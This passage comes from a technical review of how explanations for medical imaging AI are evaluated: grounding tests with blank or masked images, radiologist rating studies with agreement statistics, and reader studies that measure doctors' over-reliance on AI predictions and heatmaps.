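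Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *CURE*, trained a newer model, concentrating on the phrases and regions it handled worst. In one test, models had to draw a box for a phrase from a report. On PadChest-GR, CURE's IoU was 0.453, compared with 0.280 for MAIRA-2. But MAIRA-2 had been trained on PadChest-GR only to write whole reports, according to *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025), whereas CURE had also been trained to draw boxes for its phrases. On MS-CXR, where both models had been trained on this task, the gap was much smaller, with 0.552 for CURE and 0.495 for MAIRA-2. On VinDr-CXR, which was not in CURE's training data, CURE scored 0.243 and MAIRA-2 scored 0.161.

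EliSeg, a system developed by Peng and colleagues, takes a radiologist's report and outlines its findings on the film. Reports also mention diseases that are absent, uncertain or in the past, so the system must first identify which findings to outline. One component uses each sentence and the film to propose a set of outlines. A separate language model uses only the text to list the findings that are currently present. If the two give different numbers of outlines for a sentence, the first component runs again with the language model's number.

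Peng and colleagues tested this on 600 mentions that should not produce an outline. EliSeg wrongly drew one for 14.2% of them. An existing segmentation model, ROSALIA, did so for 58.0%, or 24.7% when a program that labels reports filtered its input. Another model, GSVA, did so for only 3.5%, but it hardly ever outlined real findings properly (IoU 1.4%). For real findings, EliSeg had a pooled IoU of 59.4%, compared with 53.9% for ROSALIA with the filter. Giving EliSeg the correct list of findings raised its score only to 60.8%, so most of the remaining error came from drawing the outlines.

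CheXlocalize has no reports, so Peng and colleagues told EliSeg which finding to outline and tested only its drawing component. The pooled IoU was 31.9%, about half of EliSeg's score on its main test set and slightly above ROSALIA's 29.6%. This result shows how well the outlines transfer to another dataset but doesn't test whether EliSeg can interpret a report. EliSeg also can't correct the radiologist reliably, because the language model that checks the findings isn't given the X-ray.

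### Correct boxes without an image

Messina and colleagues show an X-ray on which MAIRA-2 reported a fracture of the left collarbone and put a box in roughly the right place for that bone. The collarbone was intact. The box showed that the model could locate a collarbone, which doesn't require detecting any sign of a fracture.

Models can produce correct boxes even without an image of the patient. Yang and colleagues asked four systems to locate and describe 2,381 sets of anatomical regions on 500 films, then replaced every film with a black image. A set passed if the predicted box for every region in it had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference box.

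| System | Passed with the real film | Passed with a black image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CURE | 71.10% | 29.11% |
| ChEX | 19.74% | 17.98% |
| RadCarve | 76.94% | 2.77% |
| RGRG | 75.85% | 0.55% |

A system can place a box using the usual positions of the lungs and heart, as the average mask does, so a correct box around a large finding may be no evidence that the system used the image at all. A box around a small nodule would be much harder to guess.

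A written explanation may not depend on the image either. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one, and all four reported disease every time. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, report that LLaVA-RAD, a model for chest X-rays, gave the same answers from the text alone 99.1% of the time. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) explains that this can happen when a model learns that questions phrased in a certain way nearly always have the answer "yes". Its test compares the real image with a blank one, one with shuffled pixels, a similar image from another case, and no image. Any accuracy that remains without a usable image must come from the text.

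### Hiding the marked region

A model can use the image and still ignore the region it marks. Researchers can check this with a version of the deletion test by covering the marked box, generating the report again, and seeing whether the finding is still there. As with heatmaps, they also need to cover a patch of the same size elsewhere as a control. If the finding disappears only when they cover the box, the text depends on something inside it.

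A model can describe locations convincingly and still report many findings after the relevant region has been hidden. Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region where each disease would be visible in 300 films. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, still reported the hidden finding in 47.4% of cases, and in 75.0% of pneumothorax cases. In a separate blinded comparison, radiologists had rated its descriptions of location 4.34 out of 5, higher than those of GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL reported the hidden finding in 19.6% of cases. That rate fell to 4% when the researchers trained the model on radiologists' spoken reasoning and the places they pointed to as they spoke.

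A finding that persists when the region is hidden isn't necessarily invented, because a pneumothorax can leave signs elsewhere, such as a chest drain or a displaced heart. A model can also achieve a low rate of persistent findings simply by rarely reporting disease. On two other datasets, Qwen3-VL identified the disease in only 4.3% of abnormal films.

Sadanandan and Behzadan included the control patch in a test of CheXagent-2, a chest X-ray model. They asked the model whether a finding was present and measured the margin between its preferred answer and the alternative. On VinDr-CXR, graying out the radiologist's box reduced this margin by 0.568 more than graying out a random region of the same size. Blurring gave a difference of 0.692, so the gray patch was not the cause. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. The model thus depended detectably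 on the annotated region in only one of the two datasets, so a hospital can't rely on a test done elsewhere.

They also checked whether attention heatmaps, which show how much weight a model gives each part of the image as it writes, could replace the hiding test. For three versions of MedGemma and for Qwen3-VL on PadChest, regions with more attention tended slightly to matter less when hidden. LLaVA-RAD showed a weak positive correlation, but hiding parts of the image barely affected its answers.

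Generated reports contain many findings, and somebody has to choose which region to hide for each. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, automate this. Their method, CLEAR, splits the report into phrases, uses a separate model to find a region for each phrase, disturbs that region, and asks for a new report. It then measures how well the original phrase $c_i$ survives:

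$$p_i=\max_{c'\in S(R_i')}\mathrm{sim}(c_i,c')$$

Here $S(R_i')$ is the set of phrases in the new report and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity of meaning. CLEAR estimates the risk that the image never supported a phrase by combining this value with other signs, such as whether the phrase has become negative and how well it still matches the image. On MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR detected unsupported phrases with an area under the precision-recall curve of 90.23%, compared with 85.10% for an earlier method.

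CLEAR needs several signs because a phrase can rightly remain after part of the image is hidden. "No pneumothorax" may still be the best answer when part of a healthy lung is hidden, and fluid spread through both lungs is still visible when one patch is covered. Models may also need the area outside the box. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) tested four models on answering questions from a cropped part of the image. Accuracy fell even when the crop followed the reference box for the relevant organ, because the crop removed clues such as which side of the body it showed.

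*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) produces an explanation by covering each anatomical region in turn and drawing a box around the one that changes the model's output most when hidden. Unlike a box written by the model, this box has a measured connection to the answer.

Written reasons need a similar test. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) trains a model to write its reasoning before it gives a bounding box. Removing or replacing the reasoning substantially changed the box, so the text influenced it. But the software that wrote the training examples was given the correct box, so the model may have learned to write justifications that don't match its own computation. Some of the text could also have no effect on the box, since replacing all of it doesn't show which parts mattered.

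Developers can also build the connection between text and regions into the model. RadCarve selects a set of regions, then writes each passage from their features. Yang and colleagues tested this connection on 86,011 passages about more than one region. Removing one region at a time made each token of the reference text about half as likely on average, and substituting other regions of the same film had a larger effect. The text therefore depends on the selected features, but those features, like the grid cells of DenseNet-121, may carry information from elsewhere on the film.

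## Asking radiologists to rate explanations

High ratings from radiologists didn't guarantee that MedGemma 1.5's findings depended on the relevant part of the film, and the same can be true of heatmaps. Researchers still ask doctors for ratings because doctors can judge things an outline leaves out.

### What a rating adds to an overlap score

An outline shows where the disease is, but not how much each part of the examination matters. Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons how they read the different sequences of a brain MRI. One estimated spending 90% of the time on T1C, the sequence taken after an injection of contrast dye. In another comment, a neurosurgeon gave 75 out of 100 to a heatmap that located the tumour well on a different sequence, FLAIR, because they wanted it to prioritise T1C. The dataset has a single tumour outline for all the sequences, so an ordinary overlap score could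 not have reflected that preference.

Like an overlap score, a rating can't establish that the heatmap reflects how the model works or improves diagnosis. It may not even show that the doctor understood the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them.

### Designing a rating study

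Small differences in wording can change what a rating measures. Jin and colleagues asked "how closely the highlighted areas of the heatmap match with your clinical judgment?" Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, asked ophthalmologists how consistent the highlighted regions were with the AI's diagnosis. Suppose a model mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax and the heatmap marks the fold. A radiologist who recognises the fold might rate the map low on the first question and high on the second. The two questions are nearly equivalent when the AI is right, so the wording matters most for wrong predictions.

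Some questions ask about two things at once. In *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), three radiologists answered "How clear and clinically meaningful is the provided explanation?" A sharp map that highlights irrelevant tissue is clear but not meaningful, and a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't show which part of the question lowered it. Other studies ask too many questions about the same thing. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova et al.) reviewed 42 medical studies and found that some asked up to four similar questions about a single quality, which tires the doctors without adding much information.

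Most of those studies used rating scales, usually with five points. The steps may not be equal, since a doctor might move from 1 to 2 more readily than from 4 to 5. Researchers should report the median and the share of high ratings as well as the mean, as Maliagkani and colleagues did.

Raters should not know which method produced a map, especially not which one the researchers invented. They need to see the AI's prediction if the question refers to it, but nobody should tell them whether it is correct. The sample needs enough wrong predictions to show whether ratings fall when the AI fails. Researchers should choose the cases at random. Nauta and colleagues point out that the examples in papers on explanation methods may be cherry-picked.

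A rating also needs something to compare it with. One option is to mix in sham heatmaps, such as another patient's map, a map from an untrained network or the average mask. If doctors give real maps 3.4 out of 5 and shams 3.2, little of the real maps' score comes from the information in them. Another option is to include cases with no explanation. Wagner and Schlippe did this, and their participants rated understandability at 3.67 for bounding boxes, 3.24 for no explanation and 2.73 for heatmaps. Without the comparison, 2.73 might have seemed a middling result. Heatmaps also scored lowest on whether they speed up diagnosis. Wagner and Schlippe conclude that heatmaps slow it down, but that score measures participants' opinions about speed, not how long they took. Of the 42 studies that Babakov and colleagues reviewed, 16 evaluated an explanation without comparing it with any alternative.

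Studies are usually small because doctors have little time. Babakov and colleagues found that most of the 42 studies they reviewed involved ten or fewer specialists, who each saw ten or fewer cases. Twenty-nine reported no test of statistical significance, and none of the 42 had registered its plan in advance. Adding doctors doesn't make up for having few cases. A hundred radiologists rating two films would give a precise average for those films but almost no information about other patients.

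### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

If two radiologists rate the same heatmap 1 and 5, their average of 3 describes neither opinion. Researchers therefore report how far raters agree, often with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same heatmap. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated as the average disagreement between any two ratings in the study, whichever heatmaps they belong to. The disagreement between two numerical ratings is the square of their difference. In the table, two radiologists rate three heatmaps from 1 to 5.

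| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good agreement | 1 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Chance agreement | 1 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Both rows contain the same six ratings, so only the pairing differs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means raters agree less than chance would predict. By a common convention, values below 0.67 are too low to support conclusions. Alpha can also be low because the maps are all about equally good. If every rating is a 3 or a 4, the radiologists never differ by more than one point, but alpha may still be close to 0. Studies should therefore report the range of the ratings alongside alpha.

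When doctors compare several methods, Kendall's W measures how similarly they rank them, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

### Sixteen heatmap methods and six neurosurgeons

Jin and colleagues combined doctors' ratings with computed scores in their 2022 evaluation of 16 heatmap methods. The heatmaps were for a model that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower-grade or high-grade from four MRI sequences (T1, T1C, T2 and FLAIR), with about 88% accuracy. Six neurosurgeons learned how accurate the model was, then saw its prediction for a new patient, along with a video of the heatmaps that ran through the scan slice by slice. The survey took an hour, and two of them also gave interviews.

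From the doctors' comments, the researchers concluded that a good heatmap should prioritise the important sequences and locate the right features in each. They built a score around this, called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

$$\mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\,s_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m},\qquad s_m=\frac{\sum_{i\in L_m}S_m^i}{\sum_i S_m^i}$$

$S_m^i$ is the heatmap's value at point $i$ in sequence $m$, and $L_m$ is the outlined tumour, so $s_m$ is the share of that sequence's heatmap that falls inside the outline. The weight $\varphi_m$ measures how much the model relies on the tumour in that sequence. To calculate it, the researchers blanked out the tumour in different combinations of sequences and averaged the effect on accuracy, using the same method from game theory as SHAP.

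Suppose the weights are 1 for T1C, 0.5 for FLAIR and 0 for the other two. If a map has 60% of its value inside the tumour on T1C and 20% on FLAIR, its score is (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5 = 0.47. Swapping the two percentages lowers the score to 0.33.

The formula captures only part of what the doctors asked for. It calculates each share within one sequence, so a heatmap could put 99% of its brightness on T2, which has no weight here, and still get a perfect score if the faint remainder on T1C and FLAIR fell inside the tumour. The weights also come from the model, so if the model relied mainly on FLAIR, a map could score well and still frustrate a doctor who wanted to see T1C.

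Jin and colleagues also tested faithfulness in three ways. They trained a second model on scans with artificial tumours, which let them establish that it relied on the tumour's shape on T1C. They then used MSFI to check whether the heatmaps highlighted that feature. On the real scans, they compared each heatmap's ranking of the four sequences with how much the model depended on each one. Finally, they ran a deletion test and subtracted the result for random deletion. The table shows six of the 16 methods, and higher is better in every column.

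| Method | Doctors' rating (0–1) | MSFI | IoU | Known feature | Sequence ranking | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
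| Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Not possible | 0.16 |

The doctors rated SmoothGrad highest of all 16 methods, but its IoU was 0.02 and it almost completely missed the feature the second model relied on. No method was best on every faithfulness test. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding the known feature, Input × Gradient was best at ranking the sequences, and LIME did best on the deletion test. Grad-CAM can't rank the four sequences because it produces one map for all of them.

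Across the rated maps, the doctors' average rating correlated at 0.43 with MSFI and 0.26 with IoU. The unweighted share of the map inside the annotation also correlated at 0.43, so weighting the sequences brought the score no closer to the ratings. MSFI also had an advantage over IoU because Jin and colleagues had derived it from comments by the same doctors who gave the ratings.

### How far the glioma ratings can be trusted

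The participants were five residents and one fellow, with an average of 3.2 years in neurosurgery, and none was a radiologist. According to the appendix, the researchers randomly selected one correctly graded and one wrongly graded scan, so the ratings seem to come from only two patients. The published figures fit this. Plain gradient maps had a mean rating of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is possible on a scale from 0 to 1 only if the deviation was calculated from two or three numbers. But the IoU values are averages over the whole test set, so SmoothGrad may have matched the tumour better on the two scans the doctors saw.

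The doctors also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, meaning that they disagreed about the same map 84% as much as would be expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which in its usual form gives no credit for near agreement, was −0.017.

Low agreement weakens any correlation with the ratings. If the differences between doctors are random noise and alpha approximates the reliability $\rho$ of one doctor's rating, the reliability of an average over $k$ doctors is

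$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For six doctors and $\rho=0.16$, the reliability of the average rating is 0.53. Even a perfect score could be expected to reach a correlation of at most the square root of that, about 0.73. Dividing by 0.73 raises the correlation with MSFI from 0.43 to 0.59 and with IoU from 0.26 to 0.36. The true relationships may therefore be stronger than the published ones. But the correction doesn't apply if the doctors disagreed because they wanted different things from a heatmap, since they would then have had no shared opinion for a score to match.

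It is also unclear whether MSFI matches the ratings better than IoU does. If the correlations come from 32 maps, one per method for each of two scans, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.10 to 0.68 for MSFI and −0.10 to 0.56 for IoU. The real uncertainty is greater, because 16 maps of one tumour are not independent. Leaving out a single method, Grad-CAM, also reduces the correlation between average rating and average MSFI across the 16 methods from about 0.34 to about 0.15.

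The study also tested whether a plausible heatmap signals a correct prediction. It used the computed score, MSFI, because the ratings covered only two scans, far too few for this test. MSFI differed significantly between right and wrong predictions for 12 of the 16 methods, but the values overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly have told from a single map whether the prediction was right. Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the methods met the clinical requirement of indicating when the model is wrong.

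Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, an extended version of this work, that researchers should establish faithfulness before they consider plausibility. They prefer a computed score to doctors' ratings because ratings are subjective and open to bias.

### Ratings of retinal scans, chest X-rays and tissue

Maliagkani and colleagues recruited more doctors for their study of optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to produce cross-sectional images of the retina. One ophthalmologist and one AI specialist from the research team first reduced 12 heatmap methods to three. Then 21 ophthalmologists rated each of the three from 0 to 4 on ten images. The order was random, and the doctors didn't know that one method was new.

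| Method | Mean rating | Ratings of 3 or 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRAST (the new method) | 2.49 | 61.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.67 | 24.3% |
| CGFM (a mixture of two kinds of map) | 1.41 | 20.5% |

TRAST's lead was statistically significant, but the doctors' rankings of the methods varied considerably (Kendall's W = 0.34). In a supplementary round with 20 more images, W rose to 0.81, but only four doctors took part, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

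The ophthalmologists preferred TRAST even though Grad-CAM++ located features more precisely. Grad-CAM++ also marked scattered spots in irrelevant places, whereas TRAST's maps were broader and followed the anatomy. Maliagkani and colleagues acknowledge that smooth maps may simply be more convincing, and that the ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

This caveat matters because of how TRAST works. It compares the network's internal description of each small patch with the average for the whole image and highlights the patches that differ most, without using the score for any disease. Randomising the final classification layer could therefore change the diagnosis completely without changing the map. The doctors rated how well each map fitted the AI's diagnosis, and they gave TRAST the highest marks even though its map would have been the same for any diagnosis. Diseased tissue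 often looks different from its surroundings, so a map of unusual patches can fit the right diagnosis without explaining how the model reached it.

For chest X-rays, *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a small study in which two radiologists rated heatmaps without seeing the reference boxes. Their average ratings were 3.27 and 3.22 out of 5, though similar averages don't show that they agreed on individual maps. The ratings had correlations of 0.46 and 0.43 with IoU, and 0.60 and 0.54 with the contrast-to-noise ratio, which compares the heatmap's values inside and outside the box without applying a threshold. In the glioma evaluation, too, a score that uses the heatmap's full range of values matched the ratings better than IoU. Both differences are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because doctors look at the whole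 colour overlay, not a thresholded region.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten radiologists gave heatmaps for prostate MRI poor ratings for trust, understandability and clinical utility, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places.

An explanation's overlap with pathologists' outlines doesn't show that pathologists would approve of it. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinical workflows because it was fast and had the highest IoU, 0.52, with existing outlines of breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. SHAP did best on faithfulness. No pathologist rated any of the maps, and da Silva notes that formal regulatory acceptance would also require a study with pathologists. The IoU comparison covered only images that the model had classified correctly, so it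 can't show whether a Grad-CAM++ map would look less convincing when the model was wrong.

### When a rating rewards agreement

The main danger of asking doctors for ratings is that a map may score well because it confirms what the doctor already thinks. Suppose a radiologist overlooks a thin rim of air at the top of a lung. A heatmap that marks the rim seems to highlight nothing, so the radiologist gives it 1 out of 5, even though it could have corrected the report. Jin and colleagues made this more likely by asking directly about agreement with the doctor's own judgement. In the study of 35 neurosurgeons, ratings were also higher when the doctor's final decision agreed with the AI.

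*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a paper on language models, argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. A developer who picks the heatmap that radiologists rate highest may therefore be selecting for persuasiveness.

Researchers can check for this by asking doctors to record a diagnosis and outline the disease before they see the AI's output. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* had some of the data needed, because it scored heatmaps against both reference outlines and the clinicians' own. The most informative cases are those where the doctor's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right. The ratings contain information about the map if doctors still give high ratings to maps that mark the real disease, but they mostly measure agreement if doctors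 prefer maps that match their own mistaken outlines.

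## Measuring the effect of explanations on diagnosis

Doctors can prefer an explanation that makes their diagnoses worse. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI's findings on chest X-rays. The AI gave its finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. In a survey afterwards, participants ranked the written explanations highest and the heatmaps lowest. Yet when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanations than with the heatmaps.

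Researchers therefore have to measure clinical usefulness from doctors' decisions. They do this in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret cases with different kinds of assistance and researchers compare their answers with the correct diagnoses.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A reader study of an explanation needs three conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, and the prediction with the explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two, since the prediction alone can help a great deal. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model that estimates the age of a pregnancy from images. The average error of ten sonographers fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's predictions without any explanation. Without the prediction-only condition, the researchers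 might have attributed this improvement to the explanation.

The cases also need to include wrong predictions. If the AI is always right, doctors do best by agreeing every time, so any explanation that makes them more compliant will look helpful. The quality of the explanations should vary too. Kayser and colleagues sorted their cases by whether the AI was right and by how much correct information radiologists found in the explanation. Pneumothorax can illustrate the four combinations:

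| AI's prediction | Rating of the explanation | Term | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | High | Convincing | The heatmap marks the air |
| Right | Low | Confusing | There is a pneumothorax, but the heatmap marks the shoulder |
| Wrong | Low | Revealing | There is no pneumothorax, and the heatmap marks the shoulder |
| Wrong | High | Misleading | There is no pneumothorax, but the heatmap marks a skin fold that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung |

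Researchers can arrange the conditions in several ways. If each doctor reads a case without AI, then with the prediction, then with the explanation, differences between doctors or cases don't affect the comparison. But by the third answer, the doctor has looked at the image three times and already answered twice. Reading the same cases in a separate session for each condition avoids this, although doctors may remember some of them. Using different cases for each condition removes the memory problem, but one condition may get harder cases unless the researchers rotate them. Assigning different doctors to each condition requires many more participants because doctors vary in skill.

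### What to measure

Studies should measure accuracy against a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the AI. For a tumour, a biopsy can provide one. For many findings on chest X-rays, the best available reference is the opinion of several experts who haven't seen the AI's output. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, three radiologists decided by majority vote whether each finding was present, but they knew that the AI had predicted it. If this made them more likely to agree with the AI, it would look more accurate than it was, and participants who rightly disagreed with it would be marked wrong.

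Overall accuracy can hide two opposite errors. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. The other error is rejecting advice that is right, often called under-reliance. If each doctor gives an answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can calculate both:

$$\text{Over-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers changed to the AI's wrong answer}}{\text{right first answers where the AI was wrong}}$$

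$$\text{Under-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong answers kept}}{\text{wrong first answers where the AI was right}}$$

Unless researchers record each doctor's answer before showing the AI's prediction, they can only count how often the final answer matches a wrong prediction. That count includes doctors who would have made the same mistake on their own.

Explanations also take time to read. Kayser and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film with no explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with a heatmap and text. The extra time may be worthwhile if accuracy improves, but not if it stays the same.

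*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports that an AI with explanations significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses compared with a conventional AI. Their accuracy also rose, but not significantly. Higher confidence is an improvement only if clinicians gain it mainly when their diagnoses are correct, so researchers should report confidence separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses.

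### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used all three conditions in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, the experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, rated heatmaps higher when they agreed with the AI. The neurosurgeons read MRI scans of gliomas and classified each tumour as a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma. Pathology supplied the correct answers. The AI was right about 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%.

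The neurosurgeons answered three times for each scan, first without AI help, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a heatmap. The researchers made the heatmaps with SmoothGrad because it did best of 16 methods on a deletion test. The table gives the published average accuracy and an average calculated from the individual results of the 29 neurosurgeons who read all 25 scans.

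| Condition | All 35 | The 29 who finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| With the prediction | 87.7% | 85.8% |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 88.5% | 86.3% |

Across all 35 neurosurgeons, the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 points (p = 0.002), and adding the heatmap raised it by another 0.8 (p = 0.35). Accuracy with both was 6.0 points higher than without AI (p = 0.0004). If the experiment had not recorded the answers given with the prediction alone, that 6.0-point gain would have looked like strong evidence for the heatmap.

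Even the 0.8-point gain may be too high. Six neurosurgeons stopped early, four of them after two or three scans, but each counts as much in the average as someone who read all 25. One who stopped after eight scans went from 87.5% to 100% by changing one answer after seeing a heatmap, and that change accounts for almost half of the 0.8 points. Among the 29 who finished, the heatmap added about half a point.

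Twenty-four of the 35 neurosurgeons had the same accuracy before and after seeing the heatmaps, eight improved, and three got worse. Their individual results give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 2.0 points for the heatmaps' effect. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for these scans under these conditions, although other scans might give a different result.

The neurosurgeons changed 44 of 759 decisions after seeing the prediction and 13 after seeing the heatmap. These changes explain most of the difference between the effects of the prediction and the heatmap.

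| Change of answer | After the prediction | After the heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the AI's right answer | 36 | 6 |
| To the AI's wrong answer | 8 | 2 |
| Away from the AI's wrong answer | 0 | 3 |
| Away from the AI's right answer | 0 | 2 |

After seeing the AI's prediction, none of the neurosurgeons changed an answer that already agreed with it, so the improvement probably didn't come from looking at the scan again. They moved towards the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. Only the heatmap led anyone to reject a wrong prediction they had agreed with, as a safeguard should, and this happened only three times.

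These counts also show why it matters to record an answer before showing the prediction. The neurosurgeons were initially right in 50 decisions where the AI was wrong, and they switched to its answer in 8 of them, so over-reliance was 16%. After seeing the prediction, they gave the AI's answer in 47 of all 89 decisions where it was wrong, so over-reliance would have seemed to be 53% if the researchers had recorded only these later answers. In 39 of those 47 decisions, the neurosurgeon had already given the wrong answer before seeing the prediction.

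### What the fixed order leaves open

The neurosurgeons always saw the heatmap last, after they had already answered twice, and people are often reluctant to change a judgement they have just made. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this reluctance from the effect of the heatmap. A heatmap shown together with the prediction might have changed more answers, for better or worse. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some doctors to see the prediction and heatmap together, and others to see the prediction alone.

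The heatmap also had few errors left to correct. After seeing the AI's prediction, the neurosurgeons gave only 105 wrong answers out of 759, and 29 of those concerned one scan whose official diagnosis is doubtful. Before showing each heatmap, the researchers asked the neurosurgeons whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. The neurosurgeons were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the AI. An average over all scans may therefore hide a benefit in the few cases where a doctor would choose to consult the heatmap.

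The experiment says even less about convincing heatmaps for wrong predictions, because the AI made only three errors:

| AI's error | Average heatmap rating (0–10) | Right alone | Right with prediction | Right with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glioblastoma called lower-grade | 4.13 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Glioblastoma called lower-grade | 5.07 | 25 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
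| Lower-grade glioma called glioblastoma | 6.65 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 |

Only the last of these heatmaps had an above-average rating. It couldn't mislead anyone, because all 29 neurosurgeons had already called the tumour a glioblastoma. Jin and colleagues suspect that the official diagnosis is wrong, since the scan has typical signs of glioblastoma. If they are right, the AI made no error on this scan, and the experiment contained no wrong prediction with a well-rated heatmap. (Correcting the diagnosis would not change the heatmap's measured effect, because everyone gave the same answer throughout.)

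Interviews with five neurosurgeons help explain why the heatmaps changed so few answers. Their main complaint was that a heatmap shows where the AI found something important but not what it found. One described looking at the scan again after disagreeing with the AI. This neurosurgeon usually kept their answer if the heatmap marked features they had already considered, but often changed it if the heatmap marked something they had missed, such as a small second tumour.

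Other researchers have found similar results for heatmaps. Jin and colleagues cite a study of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in which heatmaps gave no benefit beyond that of predictions alone. Kayser and colleagues cite work by Tang and others in which maps of suspicious areas did not improve the detection of lung nodules on chest X-rays.

### Heatmaps and text on chest X-rays

A written explanation can describe what the AI found as well as where. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, a typical text gave the evidence for a finding, including its location, size and severity. The model that wrote these texts was trained on real radiology reports. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM. Each participant judged 80 films, 20 with each kind of assistance, and said whether the AI's finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose the films so that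 the AI was right 70% of the time, which gave them many more errors to study than the glioma experiment had.

Averaged over all films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of assistance, but there were large differences in particular cases. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other conditions. This greater agreement helped them when the AI was right but explained itself poorly, and harmed them when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong and its written explanation was rated relatively high for correctness, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with it than when it gave no explanation.

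When the quality of the heatmap didn't match the quality of the prediction (a good map with a wrong finding, or a poor map with a right one), accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. When the two matched, combining a heatmap with text raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Some results lost significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of the combined explanation in matched cases remained significant.

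The 6.3 points are not an estimate of the benefit a hospital could expect, because nobody can tell in advance which explanations will match the correctness of the prediction without knowing whether the prediction is correct. The researchers also selected films to cover the full range of explanation ratings as evenly as possible, so a product's results could differ from their overall result. A product could do better if it rarely produced poor heatmaps for correct predictions, or worse if it often produced good-looking heatmaps for wrong ones.

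These results support the mathematical argument by Jin, Li and Hamarneh that plausibility helps only if it is higher when the AI is correct than when it is wrong. They also weaken the case for using text to overcome the limits of heatmaps. The neurosurgeons wanted descriptions, but descriptions alone made Kayser and colleagues' participants worse at catching errors.

### Doctors who reject correct advice

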